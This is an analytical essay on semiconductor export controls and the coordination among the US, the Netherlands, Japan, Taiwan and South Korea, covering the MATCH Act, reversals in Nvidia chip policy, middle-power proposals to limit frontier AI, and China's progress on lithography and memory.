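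These documents show that Japan feared China before it signed the deal, but they do not show that it was planning to restrict chipmaking tools. The 2022 law deals with supply chains, essential infrastructure, research and secret patents. Like Dutch policy, it was mainly meant to protect the country from dependence and theft. The 2023 rules applied to exports to every country and made licences easier to get for about forty friendly ones, so Japan could say that it was not singling out China. Japan probably needed less persuading than the Netherlands, but the evidence from inside the negotiations is much thinner for Japan.

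The timing of the announcements somewhat supports the view that a few states can coordinate controls by agreement. ASML and Nikon both make immersion DUV machines. If Japan had restricted them alone, ASML could have taken Nikon's Chinese customers, and vice versa. Each government therefore had reason to wait until it was sure of the other, and they announced their rules in the same month. Neither had to threaten the other. But an American official had coordinated the two promises, so the episode doesn't show that they could have done it without him.

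CSIS reports that Taiwan publicly offered to support enforcement of the American rules soon after October 2022. Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons and could hardly have refused. But its governments had been limiting what Taiwanese chipmakers could build in China since the early 2000s, because they feared losing the industry to a state that claims the island. Those limits are better evidence of a government's own interest than anything in the Dutch or Japanese record, because they began long before the present American campaign.

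In South Korea, Washington dealt mostly with companies. Samsung and SK Hynix make a large part of their memory chips at factories in China, which need American tools. Shortly after the October 2022 controls, the Commerce Department gave South Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year authorisations to keep buying these tools. Estevez said in February 2023 that the United States would probably limit how advanced such factories could become. Commerce later gave the South Korean companies open-ended permission, then withdrew it at the end of 2025 and returned to yearly approvals. Having to reapply every year gives the companies good reason not to antagonise Washington, but this influence over them doesn't show whether South Korea wants China to have fewer advanced chips.

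### The MATCH Act

The Biden administration preferred to keep its threats vague. The MATCH Act would put them into law, with dates. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced it in April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties. Under the original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the process would run as follows:

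1. Within 60 days, American agencies list the tools and the Chinese facilities that the Act covers.
2. In the meantime, diplomats ask every allied country that makes such tools to stop selling them anywhere in China. They also ask for a ban on supplying or servicing almost anything at the listed facilities.
3. After 150 days, the agencies either certify to Congress that all the allies have complied or name the ones that have not.
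4. For exports from the named countries, the United States claims authority over the tools, restricts the use of American components in them, or does both.
5. An ally that complies later can have the American controls lifted. If it weakens its own rules again, Washington has 60 days to put the controls back.

The original bill covers any foreign machine with any amount of controlled American content. It also covers machines with chips that are "presumptively" the product of American technology, so Commerce would apparently not have to trace where each chip came from. That would make it much harder for a toolmaker to avoid the controls by designing its machines without American parts.

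The agencies could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if they certified that an ally was taking concrete steps to comply. The Battle Act of 1951 left presidents much more room to make exceptions. A threat is more believable when the president has little choice about carrying it out. The bill would also reduce second-order free riding, since Congress would decide in advance who punishes an ally that doesn't comply. But a president could no longer trade a concession on tools for something he wanted more.

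Later versions gave allies more time. The amended House bill ordinarily allows 240 days, the most that the original would have allowed even with a waiver. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, still considered the proposal too broad. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that he thought Congress might have to postpone it until the new year.

But the same day, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included the MATCH Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the House could vote within days. They cite Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden and says the bill's drafters softened the Act. By his account, it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several important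 tools that companies may now sell to China. If he is right, the bill keeps the pressure on components, where the United States is strongest. ASML's DUV machines, like its EUV machines, contain American parts.

Allied conduct seems to have had little to do with the bill's sudden progress. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), lawmakers united behind three export control bills after questioning Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of his company's chips to China. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had approved adding all three to the defence bill. None of this concerned Dutch or Japanese machines. Allies therefore have some reason to doubt that good behaviour will spare them further demands.

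### The Dutch and European response

The Netherlands first tried to reassure Congress by joining the American supply-chain initiative Pax Silica in June 2026, alongside Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia. *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026) reports that the Dutch hoped to show that they were a reliable partner and that ASML needed no more restrictions. Dutch ministers also travelled to Washington about the Match Act, and *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) described a visit that month as the second in a short period. Six months later the Act was in the defence bill, so joining had not won the Dutch the exemption they wanted. It may have helped to soften the text, but nobody has shown that it did.

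By November the tone had changed. Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament the bill went too far because it also covered technology that cannot make AI chips. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency and has an interest in publicising quarrels among American allies, but Dutch and other European outlets carried similar statements. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December, according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), covering the same appearance, reports that he considered the existing agreements sufficient.

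Sjoerdsma's complaint about scope suggests a limit to the shared interest. The Dutch government accepts that China should not get the machines for the most advanced chips, but it does not accept that keeping older machines out of China is worth the cost, or that Washington should decide. CoCom's members divided in much the same way over Soviet trade. The cost this time could be large. Darroch reports that JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent because it expected the Act to reduce sales of less advanced machines to China. China now provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, so the bank seems to expect ASML to lose about half of its Chinese business.

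Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has a direct stake because it is home to some of ASML's suppliers. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed". *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that the EU shared the American aim but objected to the coercion.

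Šefčovič also called European controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). That may well be true of the machines that European law restricts. But ASML also sells a good deal of other equipment to companies on American lists, and Dutch law mostly allows those sales. The same legal sales can be what Americans call gaps and Europeans do not count as leakage.

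The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported at the end of November that EU officials were already preparing for the bill to pass. EU law gives them at least two tools. A 1996 statute lets the EU forbid European companies from obeying particular foreign laws, roughly as France and Britain did in the 1982 pipeline dispute. A newer instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the EU impose tariffs and other penalties on a country that uses trade to coerce an EU member.

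Forbidding ASML to obey Washington would leave the company with conflicting orders and would not get it any American parts. Tariffs would hurt the United States more, but every EU country would bear some of the cost, while most of the benefit would go to the Netherlands and ASML's suppliers. Portugal and Sweden could support the Dutch at a ministers' meeting without losing anything. They would be less certain to accept American counter-tariffs for ASML's sake, because retaliating against Washington would create a second-order free-rider problem among the Europeans.

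### Evidence that would separate the three views

The record up to 2024 fits the view that a dominant state must lead or compel, though the United States was at first gentler than "compel" suggests. The Dutch and Japanese agreed to controls in January 2023, before Washington had claimed authority over any of the DUV machines involved. But the allies knew that American officials could already use the foreign direct product rule, so the threat may have worked without being carried out. The officials who now wish they had been tougher assume that more pressure would have brought more compliance, but the angry European reaction to the MATCH Act gives some reason to doubt this.

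The licences of autumn 2023 and the continuing sales of older machines support the view that small groups free ride. That view does not easily explain why the Dutch gave up sales of ASML's newest DUV machines, or why the promise not to backfill seems to have held for most tools that only advanced factories need. The view that states can manage by agreement explains why the Dutch and Japanese moved together, but it has not had a fair test because the United States never stopped pressing them.

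| What happens | If a dominant state compels | If the states keep a bargain | If even a small group free rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington stops threatening but keeps its own controls | Allies loosen theirs | Allies keep theirs | Allies loosen theirs |
| Washington carries out its threats | Allies comply | Allies comply, much as they would have anyway | Allies comply on paper and license generously |
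| Nobody in Washington has asked for a restriction | Allies do nothing | Allies sometimes propose one | Allies do nothing |

Licensing records would be the best evidence for the second row, because outsiders can learn little from a published rule about how many applications officials refuse. CSIS warned in 2023 that the Dutch might never publish a change in how strictly they judged applications. If the Netherlands refused most applications for the NXT:1980i after September 2024, it was doing more than reclaiming its authority from Washington, but if it approved most of them, the sceptics would have a good case.

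For the third row, historians would need Dutch and Japanese cabinet papers from before October 2022. A proposal to restrict DUV machines or etching tools, written before any American request, would be strong evidence of a shared interest. Taiwan's early limits on its chipmakers are the closest example so far. The Dutch EUV decision of 2019 does not qualify because American lobbying preceded it.

The MATCH Act would make the first row harder to observe, because the allies' compliance is almost no evidence of what they want once American law requires it. The original bill would expire five years after becoming law. If the final version keeps that limit and Congress does not renew the law, the Dutch and Japanese governments could choose whether to keep their own rules when it expires, probably around the end of 2031.

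## Whether the group could hold the United States to a restriction

The defence bill now before Congress would bind the allies for longer than it would bind the United States. The MATCH Act's controls on allied toolmakers could last five years, but the same bill would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for only 18 months, until roughly June 2028. A privileged group gets its collective good only while its largest member is willing to bear the burden of providing it, and the US government has changed its policy on what to sell China several times in two years. An agreement to limit frontier AI everywhere would be harder still, because the allies would have to hold the United States to a restriction on its own companies.

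### American reversals on chip sales

| Date | American decision | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | President Biden issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which limits chip sales to most of the world | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts sales of Nvidia's H20 to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | It withdraws the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | It lets H20 sales resume | Looser |
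| December 2025 | It allows sales of the more powerful H200, for a 25 per cent charge | Looser |
| November 2026 | It requires licences for chips going to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |
| December 2026 | Congressional leaders put an 18-month ban on Blackwell sales into the defence bill | Tighter, if it passes |

The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers and capped the number of AI chips that the middle tier could buy. The other four producers were in the top tier. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before companies had to comply, arguing that it imposed too much paperwork on them and offended dozens of countries by placing them in the middle tier.

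Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to fall just inside earlier American limits. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the administration stopped its sale to China, then quietly backed down three months later. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare earth magnets. He also argued that Chinese developers who used American chips would come to depend on them.

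The administration and Nvidia defended the H200 decision in similar terms. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, by Technopolis News (2026), quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, calling it a "disservice to our country" to concede the Chinese market. Because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff. Critics wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power, and thought the sales gave away part of the American lead for money.

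Few chips arrived at first because Beijing was rationing imports, rather than because Washington was reluctant to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). He had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), but most of the chips that Washington had licensed for each company had to stay outside mainland China.

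A country that rations its own purchases is not becoming dependent on the seller, so the administration's main argument looks weak. The critics' fears had also not fully come true. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of the chips when it stopped shipping them in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At about $30,000 each, that would be some 80,000 chips. That is modest for an industry that puts tens of thousands in a single data centre, but not trivial for China, since American officials had expected Huawei to make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025.

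Nvidia announced the halt a day after the Commerce Department issued its rule on foreign data centres. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting time on them abroad. The rule takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Huang had resigned the week before, in a scandal involving a Singapore data-centre company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China. The scandal seems to have tightened American policy more than the allies' requests did.

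Congress now wants to make the next reversal harder. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) traces the 18-month ban to the AI Overwatch Act, which would still let Commerce approve H200 sales case by case. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the defence bill would also give Congress power over advanced chip exports. How much this power restrains a president depends on the procedure. Congress can already vote to disapprove a large arms sale, but the president can veto the resolution, and Congress has never stopped a sale that way. The ban is harder for a president to block, because he would have to veto the whole defence bill. Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

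### Whether the reversals weakened allied commitment

In the invented example, the restriction on tools and memory is worth 18 to the five producers and costs them 16. Suppose American sales of finished chips would halve its value, and let *q* be the chance that Washington allows those sales. The restriction's expected value is then 18 − 9*q*, which falls below 16 once *q* exceeds two ninths, or about 22 per cent. On these numbers, the five could think Washington will probably block the sales and still be better off giving up the restriction.

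Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American inconsistency has left the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan. An article from Bond University in Australia adds that the Dutch accepted billions of dollars in lost sales on the assumption that the United States was a reliable partner, and that erratic American trade policy is now testing that assumption. Both are arguments about how allies ought to feel, while the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, offers something closer to data. Its database shows a rapid increase in technology agreements among middle powers such as Japan and South Korea, which have real influence but far less than the United States or China. These agreements suggest that governments want alternatives to the United States, but a Japanese deal with India on data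 or ports does not loosen Japan's export controls.

There is little sign of defection on chips. The Dutch and Japanese tool controls stayed in force after the H200 decision, and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica six months later, which Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* called a big strategic win for the initiative. But Washington was threatening the allies with the MATCH Act at the same time, so they may have lost faith in the policy and complied anyway.

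The allies also had a chance to restrain the United States over the sale of the H200. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory for such processors. Either government could have objected, but neither is known to have done so, and both had companies that profited from the sale.

### The conditions for leverage, state by state

To hold the United States to an agreement limiting frontier AI, the other four states would have to do more than object. In the invented example, halting its own developers brings the United States' total cost to 13, against a gain of 10, so it refuses unless the others pay it 3 or can threaten it with a loss of more than 3. The other four gain 8 between them and could afford the payment. But the 5 assigned to halting American developers was arbitrary. If American leaders thought they were giving up a decisive military advantage,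 and valued it at 50, the shortfall would be 48. The other four could not pay that much, and a threat would have to carry a loss of more than 48.

Dylan drew his three conditions for leverage from the Dutch talks over exports to China. The table shows roughly how they apply to a demand that the United States restrain itself.

| State | What it could withhold | Hard for the United States to replace? | Would the United States lose more? | Could the state withstand escalation? |
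|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines and their maintenance | Yes | Probably not, relative to its size | Not alone; perhaps with the EU |
| Japan | Photoresist and coating machines | Yes, for some years | Possibly, for photoresist | No |
| Taiwan | Advanced logic chips | Yes, for now | Not relative to its size | No |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Partly, because Micron also makes it | Probably not | No |

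Threatening to withdraw ASML's maintenance may be more effective than threatening to withhold its new machines. ASML sells only about 70 EUV machines a year, and chip factories could keep using the ones they have. But its engineers work alongside those machines, and Dylan notes that some of their skills come only from experience, so existing production would suffer if they left. One of his interviewees said that using ASML as a weapon would take a tolerance for risk that the Dutch "have not been prepared to show".

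Japan has the best chance of hurting the United States more than itself, by withholding photoresist. Photoresist makers earn a few billion dollars a year from it, while the chips that depend on it are worth hundreds of billions. It also spoils within months, so factories cannot stockpile enough to outlast a long dispute. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, Japan restricted exports of photoresist and two other chemicals to South Korea, another of the five. Japan made 70 to 90 per cent of these chemicals, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The Tech Cold War* (2026). South Korean companies found other suppliers and began making more at home, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. The episode shows that a friendly government will sometimes use a chokepoint, and that the target quickly starts to work round it.

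Dutch and Japanese threats are hard to aim at the United States alone, because American developers mostly buy chips made in Taiwan with South Korean memory. To deprive them of new chips, the Netherlands or Japan would have to stop supplying TSMC, which would hurt Taiwan first. Only Taiwan can directly stop most of the finished processors.

Taiwan is also the state least able to risk a quarrel with the United States. It depends on American weapons, and no treaty guarantees American help if China attacks. Taiwan featured prominently in the House and Senate drafts of the defence bill that carries the chip measures, according to The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026), so the same legislators decide on Taiwan and on chips. TSMC earns roughly three quarters of its revenue from North American customers. Japan and South Korea have treaties, but they also rely on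 tens of thousands of American troops, and South Korea has a nuclear-armed neighbour. The Netherlands can share its defence with other European members of NATO.

### What the four would gain by acting together

Joint action would add little to the four states' hold over American chip supply. The United States needs every stage of chip production, just as China does, so closing one stage may be enough. Acting together would, however, let the four share the losses from American retaliation. Suppose the Netherlands withholds EUV maintenance and loses 6 to retaliation before the United States gives in. The Dutch gain 1 from the agreement, which leaves them 5 short. Japan, Taiwan and South Korea gain 7 between them, so they could cover the Dutch shortfall and keep 2.

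If losses from retaliation exceeded 8, the four would do better to drop the demand. They also could not compensate one another for every kind of loss. Japan could send the Netherlands money but could not replace an American promise to defend Taiwan. Washington could offer such a promise, or a tariff cut, to whichever government left the coalition, and each of the four would know that the others were receiving offers.

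Their motives differ too. A Taiwanese government that worries about dangerous AI probably worries more about China, and would not want American developers to stop while Chinese ones continued. The four would be much more likely to press Washington if Beijing had already accepted the same limit, and the United States would then lose less by agreeing.

Even a successful cut-off would work slowly. Existing data centres would keep running, and Chatham House points out that developers increasingly improve their systems through better methods as well as more computing power. Withholding new chips would slow American companies but not stop them, and it would give them good reason to hurry.

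### Proposals for a middle-power coalition

Much of the writing on middle powers and AI is about access, and *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy 2026) recounts why. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, less than two weeks after the company had extended Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted both restrictions. Winter-Levy concludes that supply-chain chokepoints are valuable to middle powers in almost every future, and most of all if progress is fast and the best systems are far ahead of cheap alternatives.

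Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) both call for middle powers to work together, but not to halt American development. A government can hardly use its chokepoint to demand access to frontier models and a ban on building them at the same time.

Campaigners against superintelligence have drafted an agreement that aims at a halt and that middle powers could start without either superpower. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop importing their AI services. Penalties would rise in fixed steps, up to full economic isolation, as a country did more dangerous research. The plan also allows for force, since members could claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases. The agreement would take effect once its members had a fifth of both the world's output and its population.

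Some of this design is good. The members would impose each penalty together, so none would have to go first and risk being singled out by a superpower. The starting threshold and the trade restrictions would work much as they did in the Montreal Protocol. Each superpower might eventually join for fear of facing the coalition and its rival together.

Meeting the threshold would take far more than a small group of chip producers, though. The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea have about 7 per cent of world output and less than 3 per cent of world population. Adding the rest of the EU raises those shares to roughly a quarter of output but only 8 per cent of population. They would still need India or several other populous countries, most of which make no advanced chips and want other things from Washington. Critics also object that the United States could press members one at a time.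 The drafters accept that this is a fair objection. They answer that heavy penalties for leaving might help, but that governments would ultimately have to be deeply convinced of the danger.

In his Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. If he is right, a coalition has to act early, because by the time superintelligence looks close enough to frighten most governments, a superpower might be willing to accept years of isolation to get it.

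Two other proposals would require less of the middle powers. MIRI, the institute behind the draft superintelligence agreement, argues that a coalition holding the chips, factories and cloud services could enforce a halt without every country's consent, but its draft would have the United States and China lead. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, advises middle powers to stay economically and militarily useful, and then to insist that American superintelligence be unable to crush them. That would protect them from American power but not from a superintelligence that nobody controls.

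### Whether Washington could bind itself

If the four cannot force the United States to accept a limit, the United States would have to accept one for its own reasons, and the others would need reason to believe that it had.

| Form of promise | How a later government could escape |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department rule | Withdraw it, as with the Diffusion Rule |
| Act of Congress | Pass another act, or use any waiver in the text |
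| Treaty | The president gives notice and leaves, as Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 |
| Treaty backed by chips held abroad | Leave, and lose the chips |

A treaty may bind the United States less firmly than a statute, because presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a vote in Congress. A treaty would be harder to escape if Congress also wrote its terms into domestic law. Allies should look closely at any waivers, given how presidents used the one in the Battle Act.

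In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to destroy its rivals. They find that spending money in advance is poor evidence of good faith, because a government that meant to cheat would spend it just as readily. A promise is more convincing if breaking it would cost the government money. They also warn that the gains from cheating may grow until they exceed any penalty, and that the people in charge may change. The chip sales of 2025 are a mild example of the effect of a change in leadership, since a new administration reversed its predecessor's policy within months.

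A limit on development should be easier to believe than the promise Patell and Guest discuss. To break it, a government would have to start a forbidden training run, and other states could still punish it before the run produced a system. Those states would need to detect the run in time, which would require foreign inspectors in American data centres or some technical check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests chips that would require several states' approval for a large new training run. Patell and Guest note that the technology might take several years to develop.

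*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also makes a case for bargaining before anyone knows who will win. It argues that a guaranteed 20 per cent of power after superintelligence is worth more to a country than a 20 per cent chance of all of it, and that the winner will have no reason to share afterwards. The strength of this case depends on how confident a country is of winning. Suppose a government values a share *s* of the world's power at √*s*, so that each extra bit matters less than the one before. If its chance of winning everything is *p*, it will accept any guaranteed share above *p*². That threshold is 4 per cent if its chance of winning is 20 per cent, and 64 per cent if its chance is 80 per cent. Washington therefore has less to gain from such a deal the further ahead American developers seem to be.

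The June 2026 orders to Anthropic and OpenAI show that the US government can restrain its leading developers at short notice. But the orders limited who could use the models, not what the companies could build, and the government soon lifted them. A statute would be better evidence of commitment if it stopped an American training run, stayed in force after a change of president, and inspectors from other countries could confirm that the run had stopped.

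Patell and Guest's most concrete suggestion is to keep a large number of American AI chips abroad. American companies could use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke the agreement. The host would have to be a place over which the United States had little control. Japan, Taiwan and South Korea would be poor hosts, since they would face the same pressure to return the chips as to resume sales.

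## How long the supply chain will stay in so few hands

The five producers' refusal to sell matters only while the buyer has no other supplier, whether a hegemon compels them or they keep a bargain by themselves. China is trying to build every stage of the supply chain itself. Developers also need fewer chips each year to reach a given level of capability, so China can do more with the chips it already has.

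### What China set out to make

In September 2015 the Chinese government published a roadmap with deadlines for chipmaking tools. CSIS lists the targets. The last column comes mostly from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). (A lower number of nanometres means finer circuits.)

| Target | Deadline | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms supply half of 90-nanometre lithography machines | 2020 | Missed; the main Chinese maker has sold very few |
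| Chinese firms supply 30 per cent of tools for 14- to 20-nanometre chips | 2025 | No separate figure; 35 per cent for tools of every kind |
| Production of immersion DUV machines | 2025 | About five machines expected this year |
| Production of EUV machines | 2030 | Prototypes that have made no chips |

In 2023 Chinese companies made only 3.2 per cent of the world's chipmaking tools by value. CSIS put their share of the Chinese market at 9.6 per cent, while the research firm Bernstein put it at 15 per cent. China's semiconductor industry association says the share reached 35 per cent in 2025. The association has an interest in reporting success and may count differently, but company accounts also show rapid growth. Naura, a Beijing toolmaker, was the world's fifth largest by sales in 2025, ahead of KLA. Chinese chipmakers that add capacity must now buy at least half of the equipment for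 it from domestic suppliers.

China's progress in making its own chip tools is very uneven. Chinese companies supplied more than 40 per cent of the etching and deposition tools that Chinese factories bought in 2025, but only 18 per cent of the lithography machines, mostly for older chips and packaging. Etching is also where the United States and Japan most need each other's cooperation. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura will always sell to Chinese factories, so as their tools improve, American and Japanese restrictions on etching tools achieve less.

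### Lithography

China began producing immersion DUV machines this year. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that the maker, state-owned Shanghai Aishengna, plans to produce about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML delivers roughly 130 a year. The Chinese machine can reportedly print 28-nanometre circuits in one exposure and reach seven nanometres with repeated exposures, but nobody has published its speed or accuracy.

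Many critical components of China's substitute for a Dutch machine come from Japan, and according to Tom's Hardware, delays in developing Chinese replacements for them have held this year's output to about five machines. Japan could therefore slow production by restricting parts, and it would lose far fewer sales than it would by banning exports of whole machines.

A month before this news, AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* used ASML's history to estimate in two ways when China would reach commercial production. The first counts from the start of each effort. The American-led EUV consortium began in 1997, and TSMC first made five-nanometre chips with EUV 23 years later, in 2020. China's effort began in 2015 or 2021, depending on what counts as the start, so the same interval gives 2038 or 2044. The second matches China's latest prototype to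 an old ASML machine and adds the years ASML took to get from that machine to commercial production.

| Milestone | Counting from the start of the effort | Counting from the latest prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-nanometre chips with Chinese DUV machines | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| Five-nanometre chips with Chinese EUV machines | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

These dates rest on one company's experience, so they are a starting point rather than a prediction. China could go faster because it knows which approaches worked. For example, it can skip xenon, which ASML tried as the fuel for its light source before settling on tin. China has also hired former ASML engineers and salvaged parts from old machines, and AI systems can now help with software and simulation. But China's suppliers of optics and lasers have much less experience than Zeiss and Trumpf, and its chemical companies make under 1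 per cent of the photoresist even for DUV machines.

Chinese chipmakers have also been reluctant to test domestic lithography machines when they could buy better ones from ASML, and a toolmaker learns mainly from machines running in real factories. If the MATCH Act stops them from buying ASML's DUV machines or having them serviced, they will have little choice but to help Aishengna improve its machines.

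A Chinese EUV machine is much further off. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, unveiled a 15-watt light source in October 2026. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts. Langdao Silex promises a commercial product within three to five years, but experts quoted by Jo (2026) in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to convince Washington that its restrictions are futile.

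A separate government project in Shenzhen has a prototype that produces EUV light. Beijing wants it to make chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. These dates are for a few working chips rather than commercial production, so they contradict the forecast less than they seem to. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, fourteen years before TSMC's five-nanometre chips.

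### Memory and AI chips

China's most pressing shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company yet makes it in volume, though Huawei sells processors with memory whose manufacturer it does not name. According to Digital Today, CXMT, the leading Chinese maker of working memory, hopes to mass-produce HBM3 by the end of the year and devote a fifth of its capacity to it. South Korean companies have already moved on to HBM4. In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributed CXMT's delays to technical barriers and the requirement to use domestic equipment, so Beijing's push for self-sufficiency in tools is slowing its progress in memory.

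The shortage is visible in prices. Huawei raised the quoted price of its Ascend 950DT accelerator by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than $37,000, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). But memory is scarce everywhere this year, so the price rise does not show how much of China's shortage comes from export controls.

China has more room to make the processors themselves. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) estimates that Chinese factories could process close to 100,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2026, mostly with DUV machines that ASML has already delivered. It cites a calculation that 100,000 wafers with 30 good chips on each would yield three million AI chips a year, and treats this as an upper bound. But by its own estimate the factories could process that many wafers in a month, so they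 could make far more than three million chips a year if they made only AI chips. Forecasts of Huawei's output are much lower because phones need many of those wafers and the extra processors would be of little use without memory.

In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights found that SMIC's newest process works for a phone processor but judged it unviable for data-centre chips, which are much larger and so more likely to contain a defect. For example, if 70 per cent of phone-sized chips work and defects fall at random, only about 12 per cent of AI chips with six times the area will work (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12).

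Huawei and Cambricon are set to dominate China's market for AI server chips as Nvidia retreats, according to Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*. Beijing has itself been limiting purchases from Nvidia, so a larger share for the Chinese firms does not mean that China has enough chips.

### Whether the controls speed up substitution

If export controls cause China to replace foreign suppliers, the five producers weaken their leverage by using it. American Affairs argues that before October 2022, Chinese chipmakers competing with the world's best factories did not want inferior domestic tools, but the controls left them no choice. It expects that by 2028, new Chinese factories will be able to run with half of their tools made domestically, even without government support.

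CSIS replies that Beijing wanted to replace foreign tools long before Washington restricted them. The 2015 roadmap came three years before the American action against ZTE, and a 2006 plan had called for self-sufficiency in chips. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. China also came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them without any American controls to provoke it. Research spending by Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly before and after the controls, though its growth has slowed somewhat since 2021.

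CSIS and American Affairs partly address different questions. CSIS shows that the government's goal did not depend on the controls, but accepts that they increased the desire for Chinese tools. American Affairs focuses more on whether factories would buy them. The domestic share of tool purchases more than tripled between 2022 and 2025, mostly after the period CSIS studied, which supports American Affairs' argument. But the state was also pressing factories to buy Chinese tools. China has also made the least progress in lithography, which faced some of the tightest restrictions, so the difficulty of building a tool seems to matter more than how strictly other countries withhold it. A fair test would compare restricted and unrestricted tools of similar difficulty.

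I think the controls brought forward the purchase of tools that Chinese companies could nearly make already, and did much less for tools they were not close to making. That favours restricting a few machines that are very difficult to make over restricting everything. CSIS adds that "half measures incur nearly all of the costs" of a strict policy for few of the benefits. A restriction is a half measure of this kind if one producer sells China what the others withhold, since China then has both the foreign tool and a reason to replace it.

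### Chips that reach Chinese developers anyway

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. American officials told CSIS that Huawei obtained over two million processor chips by deceiving TSMC. Huawei's best product combines two of these chips, so that would be enough for about a million units.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that a Shanghai company, INF Tech, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. I know of no reliable total for such deals. The American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres is meant to stop them.

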